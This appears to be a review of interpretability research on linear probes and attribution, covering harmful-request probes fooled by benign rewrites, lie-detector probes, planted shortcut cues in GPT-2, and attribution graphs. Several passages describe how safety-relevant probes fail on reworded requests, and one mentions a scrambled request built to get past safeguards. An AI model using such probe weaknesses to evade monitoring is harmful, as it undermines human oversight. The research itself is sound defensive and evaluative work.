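New datasets can expose cues that researchers did not think to rewrite. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested probes meant to recognise harmful requests before a model answers them. They trained a linear classifier on the last token's activation in the last layer, using one dataset of harmful requests and one of harmless requests. The models came from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families and had 4 to 72 billion parameters.

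| Texts | Correctly classified |
|---|---|
| New texts from the training datasets | over 98% |
| Harmless requests from another dataset | 79–95% |
| Harmful requests from two other datasets | 0–43% |

The bottom two rows are best read together because each new dataset contained only one class. A probe that called everything harmless would get 100% in the middle row and 0% in the bottom one. The probes came fairly close to doing that with unfamiliar texts, so part of the drop in accuracy could come from a misplaced threshold. If the harmful requests still scored higher than the harmless ones, a new threshold would restore much of the accuracy, but accuracy at a fixed threshold can't show whether they did.

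Wang and colleagues then asked how well a classifier could do with word counts alone. They used naive Bayes, which estimates from the training texts how often each word occurs in each class and chooses the class with the larger value of

P(class) × P(word₁ | class) × P(word₂ | class) × …

They also tried it with sequences of two and three words. On new texts from the training datasets, accuracy ranged from 84% to 100%, with most results above 95%. A probe's 98% accuracy on such data is weak evidence that it detects harm, because the vocabulary alone nearly determines the class. These results don't prove that the probe uses the vocabulary, since it could reach the same accuracy another way.

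Rewritten requests give more direct evidence. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each request while keeping its grammar and length, so "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes classed only 8% to 37% of these harmless rewrites as harmless. For two of the datasets, the researchers then had GPT-4o paraphrase the rewrites, and the probes classed 83% to 100% of the paraphrases as harmless. They conclude that the probes had learned the typical phrasing of the harmful datasets.

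The first result supports this conclusion well, although some rewrites were odd. The instructions to GPT-4o asked for similar-sounding substitutes, such as "lauder clothes" for "launder money". The recovery after paraphrasing is less clear evidence. These probes also tended to classify unfamiliar harmful requests as harmless, so they may have classified the paraphrases as harmless only because the wording was new. Paraphrasing the original harmful requests would provide a control. If the probes classified those paraphrases as harmless too, their classification would depend on the phrasing, whether or not the request was harmful.

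Single words also affected the probes' scores. The probes wrongly flagged 40% to 80% of a set of harmless questions with dangerous-looking vocabulary, such as "How to kill a Python process". An attribution that highlighted "kill" in such a question would probably be faithful to the score.

### The training data or the model's representation

The probes may have failed because their training data taught them the wrong direction, or because the model itself doesn't represent harm separately from phrasing. Wang and colleagues attribute the failure to the probes. When they prompted three of the models to judge whether requests were harmful, the models classified 96.5% to 100% of requests from four datasets correctly. However, these were ordinary requests, so the models could also have relied on phrasing. The harmless rewrites would have been a harder test.

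Changing the probe's design helped little. Probes on the first, middle and last layers detected only 23% to 46% of harmful requests from a new dataset. Logistic regression and a small neural network did about as badly on the harmless rewrites as the original classifier. Results were similar for models with and without training to follow instructions.

Wang and colleagues plotted the activations using principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the activations vary most, and the harmful requests overlapped with their harmless rewrites. The overlap shows that phrasing accounts for much of the variation, but not that the representation fails to distinguish harmful from harmless requests. A direction with less variation could still separate them, and a probe could find it if the training data made phrasing useless as a cue.

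*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* gives an example of such a repair. Its probes are meant to score true answers above false ones. In one test, a model receives a sum and an instruction to put the answer in square brackets. The true answer breaks the instruction, as in "(13)", while the false one follows it, as in "[11]". The results are AUROC values, each the probability that a true answer scores higher than a false one. Chance is 0.5, and 0 means every false answer scores higher than every true one.

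One existing probe was trained on true and false statements about cities and translations. In a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, its AUROC on this test was 0.105, meaning it usually scored the wrong answer that followed instructions higher than the correct one. The researchers then trained a new probe on the same kind of activation. They kept the old statements and added statements about chemical symbols and questions with instructions to give a false answer. The new probe's AUROC was 1.000. The language model had not changed, so its activations must have contained the information that the old probe missed.

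The researchers designed the new training data to separate truth from obedience, so a perfect result on this test is not very surprising. The new probe also did better on a role-play test, where the AUROC rose from 0.885 to 0.976. In this test, the instructions tell the model to play a character with false beliefs, such as a conspiracy theorist, and the probe compares a true answer with a false one. The training data did not include role-play, but the true answer goes against the instructions, as it did in the added training questions, so the test is only partly independent of that data.

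A probe that passes tests for known cues may still rely on other cues. In Gemma 4, a different probe scored almost perfectly on all three of the paper's tests for specific cues but only 0.171 on the role-play test, so something else must have misled it.

For politeness, the same procedure is to train a second probe on requests where "Ruby" is equally common in both classes, then repeat the rewriting test. If replacing "Ruby" still changes the score, the fault is probably in the model.

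### Misleading queries

Some probes clearly do more than count words. In *Structured but Silent*, Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) trained probes to recognise, before the model writes anything, what a query requires of an AI agent. Each query has three yes-or-no labels: whether it needs outside information, whether it needs calculation or other processing, and whether it requires the agent to change something, for example by making a booking.

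For comparison, they trained three classifiers on the text of the same 1,600 queries. One used counts of words and word pairs, one added short sequences of characters, and one used a separate model that turns a sentence into a list of numbers. They then tested everything on 920 ordinary queries and 220 misleading ones. One misleading query says that a report called "Current Stock" lists 44 USB-C cables, then asks for that number. The title suggests looking up live data, but the answer is in the query.

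| Method | All three labels right, ordinary queries | All three labels right, misleading queries |
|---|---|---|
| Probes in four language models | 92.5–94.8% | 58.2–62.3% |
| Three text classifiers | 83.3–86.0% | 35.9–38.6% |

The probes' lead over the best text classifier grew from 6–9 points to 20–24 points, so the probes must use information that the text classifiers miss. But the probes' accuracy fell by 30–34 points, which suggests that misleading words affect them too. Some of the fall may be because the misleading queries were harder in other ways.

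On misleading queries, the Llama probes were most accurate at predicting whether the agent must change something, with 97% correct, compared with 73% and 67% for the other two labels. The labelling rule may explain this gap. A query counts as asking for a change only if it contains an explicit verb such as "book", so "find a hotel" doesn't count even if the user plans to book one. Because these verbs define the label, a probe that detects them would be correct.

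The training data may be one reason these probes did better than those for harmful requests. Half of the training queries came in sets of eight about the same scenario, with one query for each combination of labels, so the topic could not reveal the label. Wang and colleagues' two classes came from different datasets, which could differ in topic, phrasing and length. The two studies also used different concepts and tests, so the comparison doesn't prove that the data made the difference.

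The results also complicate Wang and colleagues' use of the models' own answers. When Choo and colleagues explained the labels to the four models and gave them four examples, the models got all three labels right for only 54% to 69% of the ordinary queries, far fewer than the probes did. A model's wrong answer is therefore poor evidence that its activations lack the information.

### Datasets that limit label leakage

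Label leakage occurs when an unintended pattern in the texts gives away the label. Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *What are They Thinking?*, tried to prevent it while building datasets for the concepts of ambition, investigation, democracy and envy.

They took 30,000 short passages from old books as templates. For each one they used, GPT-4o wrote two new texts with the same sentence structure, one with the concept and one without. From the template "'I want the girls to understand this,' said Miss Anstice with decision", it produced this pair for ambition:

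- With: "I aim to reach a million followers this year," announced Jake confidently.
- Without: "I need the followers to see this," posted Sarah with certainty.

GPT-4o then labelled every text again with a different prompt, and the researchers kept only pairs with opposite labels. The resulting datasets contain 8,296 to 15,350 texts. In a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, a probe on the last token's activation detected ambition with about 91% accuracy in the middle layers.

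The word-count comparison is less reassuring because the researchers' probe still reached 87% when they trained it on the average of all the token embeddings before the first layer. Attention has not yet combined any information at that point, so the average ignores word order, much like a list of word counts.

The high accuracy alone can't show whether the classifier relies on legitimate cues, leakage, or both. "Aim" is a fair sign of ambition, just as "please" is of politeness, but GPT-4o may also have preferred certain neutral words when writing ambitious texts. Abdelwahab and colleagues acknowledge that subtle patterns may remain. The same generator produced their training and test texts, so any such pattern would also raise the test accuracy.

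They also ran control tasks in which they shuffled either the labels or the input tokens before training, and accuracy fell to about 50%. This shows that the probe's accuracy depends on a real relation between texts and labels, but a leaked word would provide one. A probe that had learned only that ambitious texts contain "announced" would also fail on shuffled labels.

Longer texts gave better evidence that the probes use more than a list of words. For each concept, the researchers generated 50 stories of 32 sentences, with the concept in only two sentences of each story. For ambition, the last-token probe's output rose above 0.5 in those two sentences and fell afterwards. The average over all tokens so far did not show this pattern, because the many neutral words diluted the signal.

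Attribution could help show which words the 87% depends on. For a probe on averaged input embeddings, each token's share of the score is exactly the dot product of its embedding with the probe's weights, divided by the number of tokens. Ranking the vocabulary by these dot products would show whether "aim" and "reach" or words like "announced" raise the score most.

### Concept vectors that hold across contexts

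A concept vector can fail in a new context even without a spurious cue, because the model may represent the concept differently there. CARE, a method by Karlekar, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Do You CARE to Generalize?*, allows for both causes. It splits the concept vector for each context z into a shared part w₀ and a context-specific part r_z at right angles to it:

score in context z = w₀ · h + r_z · h + constant

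For politeness, the contexts could be the Ruby and Python communities. Training adjusts both parts together so that the combined score predicts the label. A second term in the training objective favours an r_z that predicts the label by itself, and an optional third penalises a shared part that works much better in some contexts than in others. Users who don't know a text's context can use w₀ alone instead of the full score.

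To test the method, Karlekar and colleagues used training data in which the context was closely tied to the label. In one task, the label was whether the subject of a sentence was singular or plural. In the training data, 95% of the singular subjects were simple phrases like "The grandfather", while 95% of the plural ones had a relative clause. In another task, 95% of the harmless requests were direct, and 95% of the harmful ones were disguised as role-play or in other ways. The test data kept this link, removed it or reversed it.

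| Task and model | Concept vector | Link kept | Link removed | Link reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singular or plural, GPT-2 | Difference of means | 93.3% | 50.0% | 6.0% |
| | Logistic regression | 93.2% | 56.6% | 19.2% |
| | CARE, shared part | 99.4% | 90.9% | 84.5% |
| Harmful requests, Gemma-2B | Difference of means | 94.7% | 69.3% | 44.0% |
| | Logistic regression | 94.5% | 70.8% | 46.5% |
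| | CARE, shared part | 91.0% | 86.8% | 81.5% |

A vector that detected only relative clauses would score about 95%, 50% and 5% on the first task. The difference-of-means vector scored very close to this, so it captured almost nothing about singular and plural. The ordinary test, with the link intact, did not reveal the problem.

CARE doesn't always solve this problem. For harmful requests in Qwen2.5-7B, the shared part at layer 10 classified only 44.5% of examples correctly when the link was reversed. This was better than logistic regression's 33.6% but worse than chance. Across all tasks, models and test conditions, one of CARE's two versions was significantly more accurate than every other method in 28 of 30 cases.

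The shared part also did well in new contexts. For toxic statements about five groups of people absent from the training data, it was the most accurate method in 11 of 15 combinations of group and model layer. On 400 requests from a separate dataset, WildGuard, the shared part from Gemma-2B reached 79.7%, compared with 66.5% for the best alternative. The full score reached only 64.7%, so adding the context-specific part made the classification worse.

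It is hard to tell from a context-specific part's accuracy alone whether it carries the concept or a spurious cue. Karlekar and colleagues propose swapping these parts between contexts and measuring how much accuracy falls. In data they constructed with a known answer, swapping barely changed accuracy when the shared direction carried the whole concept, but lowered it sharply when the concept had different directions in different contexts.

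The method requires someone to name the contexts in advance, and each context must contain examples of both classes. If every polite request came from the Ruby community and every rude one from the Python community, no calculation could separate politeness from topic. In this test, 5% of the examples were exceptions to the pattern, which gave CARE some data for telling the two apart.

The split could also make an attribution more informative. By the linearity axiom, a word's integrated-gradients attribution for the full score is the sum of its attributions for the shared part, w₀ · h, and the community-specific part, r_z · h. If the attribution for "please" comes mainly from the shared part, the word raises the score in much the same way in both communities. If the attribution for "gem" comes mainly from the part specific to Ruby, the word is a good candidate for the rewriting test.

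## Tracing and switching off the computation behind a concept

If replacing "gem" lowers the politeness score of a request, the score depends on that word, but the test doesn't show how. "Gem" may activate a feature for programming that a biased probe counts towards politeness. Or it may activate the same feature as "please", in which case a better probe wouldn't help. To find out which, researchers trace the computation between the word and the score. They then check the trace by ablating (switching off) a component or feature to see what changes.

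### Actor names in film reviews

In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens planted actors' names as a cue in film reviews and traced the cue through GPT-2, an early language model. They changed the names so that a "good" actor went with positive reviews and a "bad" actor with negative ones.

The planted names occurred in only 72 of the 24,862 training reviews, or about 0.3%. (The paper also prints 0.03%, which doesn't match these counts.) In Bastings and colleagues' experiments, by comparison, about one training text in six was an altered copy. GPT-2 still learned the cue:

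| Test reviews | Correct with the original actor | Correct with the misleading actor |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 84.1% | 54.3% |
| Negative | 69.9% | 33.4% |

Two thirds of the negative reviews came out as positive when they contained the "good" actor's name. The effect varied in size between pairs of actors, perhaps because GPT-2 already associated some of the names with praise or criticism.

Newer models also learn planted cues. *Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with Probe-Based Representation Entanglement* (2026) used capitalisation as a cue for the sentiment of short film reviews. When 99% of the training data followed the cue, a Llama model's accuracy on clean reviews fell from 93.2% to 49.0%, and a Gemma model's fell from 91.8% to 60.2%. This cue was far more common than the actors' names, which appeared in only 72 reviews, so the result is weak evidence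 about whether these models would learn such a rare cue.

### Path patching

Eshuijs and colleagues used path patching to find the parts of GPT-2 that carried the names' influence. The method uses two texts, such as a review with the planted name and the same review with the original name. The researcher runs the model on the first text but replaces the values along one route through the network with those the second text would produce. If the output changes, that route carries information about the name.

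Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, explain why it helps to patch routes and not whole components. Their example is a network with two layers, f₀ and f₁, each of which adds its result to what it received. Written out with a separate copy of the input for each route, the output is

G = f₁(f₀(x₃) + x₂) + f₀(x₁) + x₀

Suppose that f₀ doubles its input, f₁ triples it, and x is 1 with the planted name and 0 without it. With the name, the output is 3 × (2 + 1) + 2 + 1 = 12. Setting only x₃ to 0 lowers the output to 6, so the route through both layers contributes 6. Setting only x₁ to 0 lowers it to 10, so the route that leaves f₀ and skips f₁ contributes 2. Replacing the whole output of f₀ with 0 would lower the final output by 8, but wouldn't show how much of that drop came through f₁.

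The same experiment can measure how complete an explanation is. If someone proposes that only certain routes matter, the researcher patches all the others and computes

proportion explained = 1 − (average change after patching the other routes) / (average change after patching every route)

In the example, keeping only the route through both layers gives an output of 6. The change is 6 out of a possible 12, so this route explains 50%.

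A plausible explanation of a model's behavior can account for less than half of it. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested a standard account of how a small model continues a repeated phrase, for instance by completing "N" as "Nathan" when that name has already occurred. In this account, one attention head marks each token with the token before it, and another uses these marks to find what followed the current token the last time it appeared. The simplest version explained 28.2% of the effect. Adding routes through other first-layer heads raised this to 48.6%.

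They also stress that a result holds only for the texts used to obtain it, because a component can do different jobs on different datasets. For example, the heads that carry actors' names in film reviews may not be the ones that carry "Ruby" in a politeness score.

### From attention heads to words

Using path patching, Eshuijs and colleagues found a few attention heads that focus on the planted names. The label heads, which push the output towards "positive" or "negative", are 10.6, 10.10 and 11.2 (layer first, counting from zero). According to the paper, such heads commit the model to a label before it has processed the whole review, so the rest of the text can do little to correct them.

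The researchers turned this finding into an attribution method, Head-based Token Attribution (HTA). It first selects the heads that drive the decision. It then splits what each head adds to the activation according to the token position it came from, using the same sum over positions as in the earlier discussion of attention. Finally, it measures how far each part pushes the model towards one label. In the earlier notation, the idea is

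share of token j = Σ over the selected heads of A(t,j) · (d · W V(j))

where t is the position at which the model gives its answer, and d is the direction that separates the two labels. Suppose a head gives the "bad" actor's name an attention weight of 0.6, and the information from that position points towards "negative" with a strength of 5. The name's share is −3. If "moving" has a weight of 0.3 and points towards "positive" with a strength of 2, its share is 0.6.

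Replacing d with a politeness vector v would give an attribution for a concept score, as long as the selected heads come before the layer where the researcher reads the score. As with other ways of splitting attention by position, some of the attribution given to an actor's surname may belong to the words before it.

Eshuijs and colleagues compared HTA with integrated gradients and LIME, and concluded that HTA is effective at detecting shortcuts. It also takes less compute than LIME, since one run of the model supplies all the attention weights. But they had already used the planted names to help choose which heads to examine. Integrated gradients and LIME did not use this information, and they divide the model's whole output among the input words, so real sentiment words should also receive a share. The paper's figures for LIME are also inconsistent, so the size of any advantage is uncertain.

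A harder test would involve a cue that nobody had used to choose the heads. HTA would reveal that cue only if its effect passed through the same heads.

Switching off the heads gives more direct evidence for the trace. It reduced the loss of accuracy caused by the misleading names from about 30 percentage points to 6, so the heads carried most of the effect. The remaining 6 points presumably came through other paths in the model. Switching off the heads is a useful repair only if the model still classifies ordinary reviews well, because the same heads may also carry the effect of words like "wonderful".

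### A shortcut nobody planted

*How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) found shortcuts already present in openly available language models. When asked to complete a sentence about an animal that cannot fly, a model may answer "bird". But including "cannot" usually weakened the models' preference for the wrong answer, so some components evidently processed the word correctly while others outweighed them.

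Ablating some attention modules largely restored the right preference. The paper traces the bias to the models' original training, which makes it better evidence about ordinary models than a planted actor is. A politeness score could fail in the same way on a sarcastic request if the response to "thanks" outweighed a correct response to the sarcasm.

### Attribution graphs

Path patching works well when a researcher wants to trace a specific difference between two texts. An attribution graph instead starts from one text and maps many paths through the model at once, using sparse features as the steps.

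The features come from a transcoder. Besides attention, each layer of a language model has a part called the MLP (multilayer perceptron), which processes each token's activation separately. A sparse autoencoder reconstructs an activation, whereas a transcoder imitates what the MLP does to it, as *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) explains. It replaces the MLP's output with a short sum:

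MLP(x) ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + b

Here fᵢ is the activation of feature i (usually zero), dᵢ is the direction the feature adds, and b is a constant. *Transcoders find interpretable LLM feature circuits* tried this on models with up to 1.4 billion parameters and judged the features at least as interpretable as those of sparse autoencoders.

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) extended the idea to cross-layer transcoders, in which a feature read at one layer can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. A signal that persists through ten layers can then appear as one feature instead of ten copies. In one example, this shortened the average input-to-output path from 3.7 steps to 2.3.

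The graph's nodes are the tokens' embeddings, the active features, the output and the errors, meaning whatever part of the MLPs' work the transcoder failed to reproduce. An edge from one node to another has the weight

edge = (activation of the source) × (effect of one unit of the source on the target)

If a feature has an activation of 4 and each unit of activation adds 0.5 to the target, the edge between them is 2. To keep these effects additive, the method freezes the attention weights at their values for the given text. The edges into a feature then add up to its input.

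In most such graphs, the final target is the model's next token. Palit and colleagues' method, Concept-Targeted Attribution, uses a probe's score instead and keeps the rest of the construction the same. They built their graphs with the *circuit-tracer* software library and pruned each one to the features that together account for 80% of the effect on the target.

A graph can distinguish faults that give identical input attributions. Here are two invented graphs for a request with a politeness score of 5:

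| | Graph 1 | Graph 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Courtesy feature adds to the score | 4 | 5 |
| Programming feature adds to the score | 1 | 0 |
| Part of the courtesy feature's input that comes from "Ruby" | 0% | 20% |
| Part of the programming feature's input that comes from "Ruby" | 100% | 100% |
| Share of "Ruby" in the score | 1 | 1 |

"Ruby" has a share of 1 in both graphs. In the first, the word affects the score through a separate programming feature, and retraining the probe on balanced texts may remove that edge. If the edge remains after retraining, the model's directions for politeness and programming probably overlap. In the second, "Ruby" activates the courtesy feature itself, so the language model has already merged politeness and programming before the probe is applied.

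### Switching off the features in the graph

In the toxicity and truthfulness experiments described earlier, Palit and colleagues traced the probe's score and the next token separately, producing two graphs. They then switched off the features found in only one graph or in both. They did the same for two more concepts and a second model, with 50 prompts for each concept. The table gives the average score afterwards and, in brackets, the percentage of prompts whose next token changed.

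| Model and concept | Score before | Without features only in the probe's graph | Without features only in the output's graph | Without shared features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, toxicity | 102.5 | 41.3 (0%) | 101.8 (100%) | 36.5 (38%) |
| Gemma-2-2B, sentiment | 28.3 | −12.1 (0%) | 28.7 (100%) | 0.6 (30%) |
| Gemma-2-2B, reasoning | −21.4 | −16.4 (0%) | −20.9 (92%) | −11.2 (17%) |
| Gemma-2-2B, truthfulness | 41.9 | 29.8 (25%) | 41.8 (100%) | 2.9 (67%) |
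| Llama-3.2-1B, toxicity | 0.43 | −0.10 (0%) | 0.43 (100%) | 0.67 (78%) |
| Llama-3.2-1B, sentiment | −0.47 | 2.40 (0%) | −0.48 (100%) | 0.45 (25%) |
| Llama-3.2-1B, reasoning | 0.60 | 0.39 (0%) | 0.57 (100%) | −0.33 (58%) |
| Llama-3.2-1B, truthfulness | 0.11 | 0.11 (0%) | 0.09 (100%) | 0.08 (17%) |

In Gemma, sentiment separates as cleanly as toxicity. For both, about 200 features affect only the score, and a larger group affects only the next token. Truthfulness separates less well because its score depends mostly on features that affect both the score and the next token. Palit and colleagues suggest that checking a fact uses some of the same computation as writing the next word.

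The Llama results confirm only half of the pattern. Features found only in the output's graph again determined the next token and hardly affected the scores. Switching off features found only in the probe's graph lowered the toxicity score, but switching off the shared features raised it. The sentiment score went from −0.47 to 2.40, which the paper describes as the expected reduction in size, although 2.40 is five times as far from zero. The truthfulness score didn't move, but there was hardly anything to explain, because that probe was right only 55.2% of the time and its graph had about 11 features of its own.

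Part of the separation also follows from how the groups were chosen. A feature is missing from the output's graph because the graph gives it little influence on the next token, so switching it off should change little. The ablations show that the graph's predictions hold in practice, which isn't guaranteed. It would help to know how far the score falls when the same number of active features is switched off at random.

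### What the features respond to

After using a graph to find the features behind a score, a researcher can read the texts that activate those features and look for spurious cues. Palit and colleagues narrowed the search by fitting a linear formula that predicts a probe's score from which features are present in the prompt's graph.

For toxicity, two features in the first layer accounted for most of the prediction. One responds to insults about people's mental capacity and the other to expletives and slurs, and the presence of either shifted the predicted score by more than 17 points. Palit and colleagues chose training data that paired toxic sentences with cleaned-up versions so that the probe couldn't rely on topical keywords. But the cleaned-up versions leave out the offensive words, so the probe can still rely on those. Slurs are relevant to toxicity, but the probe may give them too much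 weight, for instance when a harassment report quotes one.

The sentiment probe is more worrying. Its most informative feature was present in 87 of 100 prompts and was about equally active in positive and negative film reviews. Palit and colleagues conclude that it detects the style of a film review. Such a feature can't help separate praise from criticism, but it can shift the score of any text that reads like a review. Input attribution could then assign some of the sentiment score to words that activate the feature but express no sentiment. Similarly, in a politeness probe trained on Stack Exchange, words that only mark a text as a programming question could receive some of the politeness score.

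This evidence is limited because the formula for sentiment predicted the scores badly, accounting for at most 23% of their variation, and 8% at the probe's layer. Something could therefore be "most informative" and still predict the scores badly. Palit and colleagues think sentiment depends on whole sentences in a way that a list of features doesn't capture.

The training data for the reasoning probe came from two datasets, one of questions that need several steps and one of questions that need only one fact. One feature appeared in the graphs of 71 reasoning prompts and none of the factual ones. It responds to comparisons such as "formal or casual". The feature seems to reflect how one dataset's writers phrased their questions, since "Is a tomato a fruit or a vegetable?" has the same form but doesn't need several steps of reasoning.

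One of the leading features for truthfulness responds to place names, and a third of the probe's sources were made up of statements about cities. Palit and colleagues describe the feature as a falsehood detector that picks up geographic mismatches, as in "The capital of France is Berlin". But "The capital of France is Paris" also contains place names. If the feature is equally active in both sentences, it detects geography, and its link with falsehood comes from the choice of examples. Comparing its activity across many such pairs would settle whether it detects falsehood or geography.

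The feature descriptions need checking. The features described as marking film reviews and slurs have the same number, so at least one description is incomplete. The paper also describes another truthfulness feature as responding to news-style factual claims in one place and to names of cities in another. Ameisen and colleagues report similar mistakes with simple addition, where every possible input can be checked. They took a feature for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 to be a feature for sums that end in 5. Features for a concept as loose as politeness are presumably harder to label.

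### What an ablation can't decide

Ablation shows which features contribute to a probe's score, but not whether they belong to the concept. For example, the biased politeness vector from earlier is v = 2a + b, where *a* and *b* are perpendicular directions for politeness and talk about Ruby. A request with two units of politeness and one of Ruby talk scores 5. Switching off the politeness feature lowers the score to 1, and switching off the Ruby feature lowers it to 4. Both experiments confirm that the graph correctly identified what contributes to the score, but they don't reveal that the Ruby feature is unrelated to politeness.

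One could instead check how well the probe separates polite from impolite requests after each ablation, using texts in which Ruby is equally common in both classes. If the separation stays the same or improves without the Ruby feature, that is good evidence that Ruby is a spurious cue. If the separation worsens, that is weaker evidence that the cue is genuine, because removing a suppressor variable would also worsen it.

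The shape of a graph can't show whether a probe relies on a spurious cue either. Palit and colleagues found that probes tend to be more accurate when their graphs have a few dominant features. In Gemma, a model given only the graphs' structure predicted the probes' accuracy with a rank correlation of 0.91. But they measured accuracy on new texts from the same datasets, where a spurious cue works as well as it did in training. A probe that relied entirely on one word might also have a graph with a few dominant features. In Llama, the relation was much weaker once they removed the average differences between concepts, with a correlation of 0.34 and a margin of error that included zero.

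They traced the plain difference between the class means, but measured accuracy with a version of that vector corrected for correlations in the activations. The 90.0% accuracy for toxicity in Gemma therefore belongs to a somewhat different vector from the one in the graph. As the suppressor example showed, this kind of correction can change which words receive a share.

### When the replacement model differs from the real one

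All these graphs describe a model in which transcoder features replace the MLPs. With Ameisen and colleagues' largest cross-layer transcoder for an 18-layer model, this replacement model predicted the same next token as the original in only 50% of test cases, which they had chosen to exclude easy predictions. To study a particular text, they add error nodes that supply what the transcoder features fail to reproduce, so that the replacement model matches the original exactly on that text.

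The two models can match exactly on one text and still respond differently to a change. When Ameisen and colleagues altered features in both, the effects were fairly similar one layer later and diverged more with each further layer. This matters for the toxicity probe because it reads layer 22 of Gemma, while its two most informative features are in the first layer. The measured drop in the score is still evidence that the traced features matter as a group, but the individual edges along such a long route are less certain.

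Error nodes also interrupt the trace, because they have outgoing edges but no incoming ones. Any part of a politeness score that comes through them can't be traced to a word. In one graph, for a request scrambled to get past a model's safeguards, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes. Requests with many typos or unusual spellings might cause the same problem. The graphs also show only active features by default, so they don't show the effect of a missing "please", and neither do word attributions.

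A transcoder can reproduce a model's behaviour but misrepresent how the model computes it. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows this in a small model of logical operations whose computation is known. The model worked in several steps, but the cross-layer transcoder represented the result as a sum of one-step effects. The usual penalty on active features can encourage this. For example, a language model might first combine "could", "you" and a verb into an indirect request, and then use that to compute politeness. A graph might connect the three words directly to politeness, which would wrongly suggest that the model treats "could" as polite by itself rather than only as part of the phrase.

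Freezing attention also hides how words influence where the model attends. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later stops after "Aunt". The model predicts "Sally", and the graph traces this to the earlier "Sally". The graph doesn't show that the model attended to that word because it also followed "Aunt". Similarly, a word that only directs attention towards "please" would get no credit for a politeness score, although replacing it could change the score. HTA has the same gap because it takes the attention weights as given.

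*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* uses a method called ACC++ to look for the signals that cause an attention head to attend to a particular token. The method needs only a single run of the model, without patching or a replacement model.
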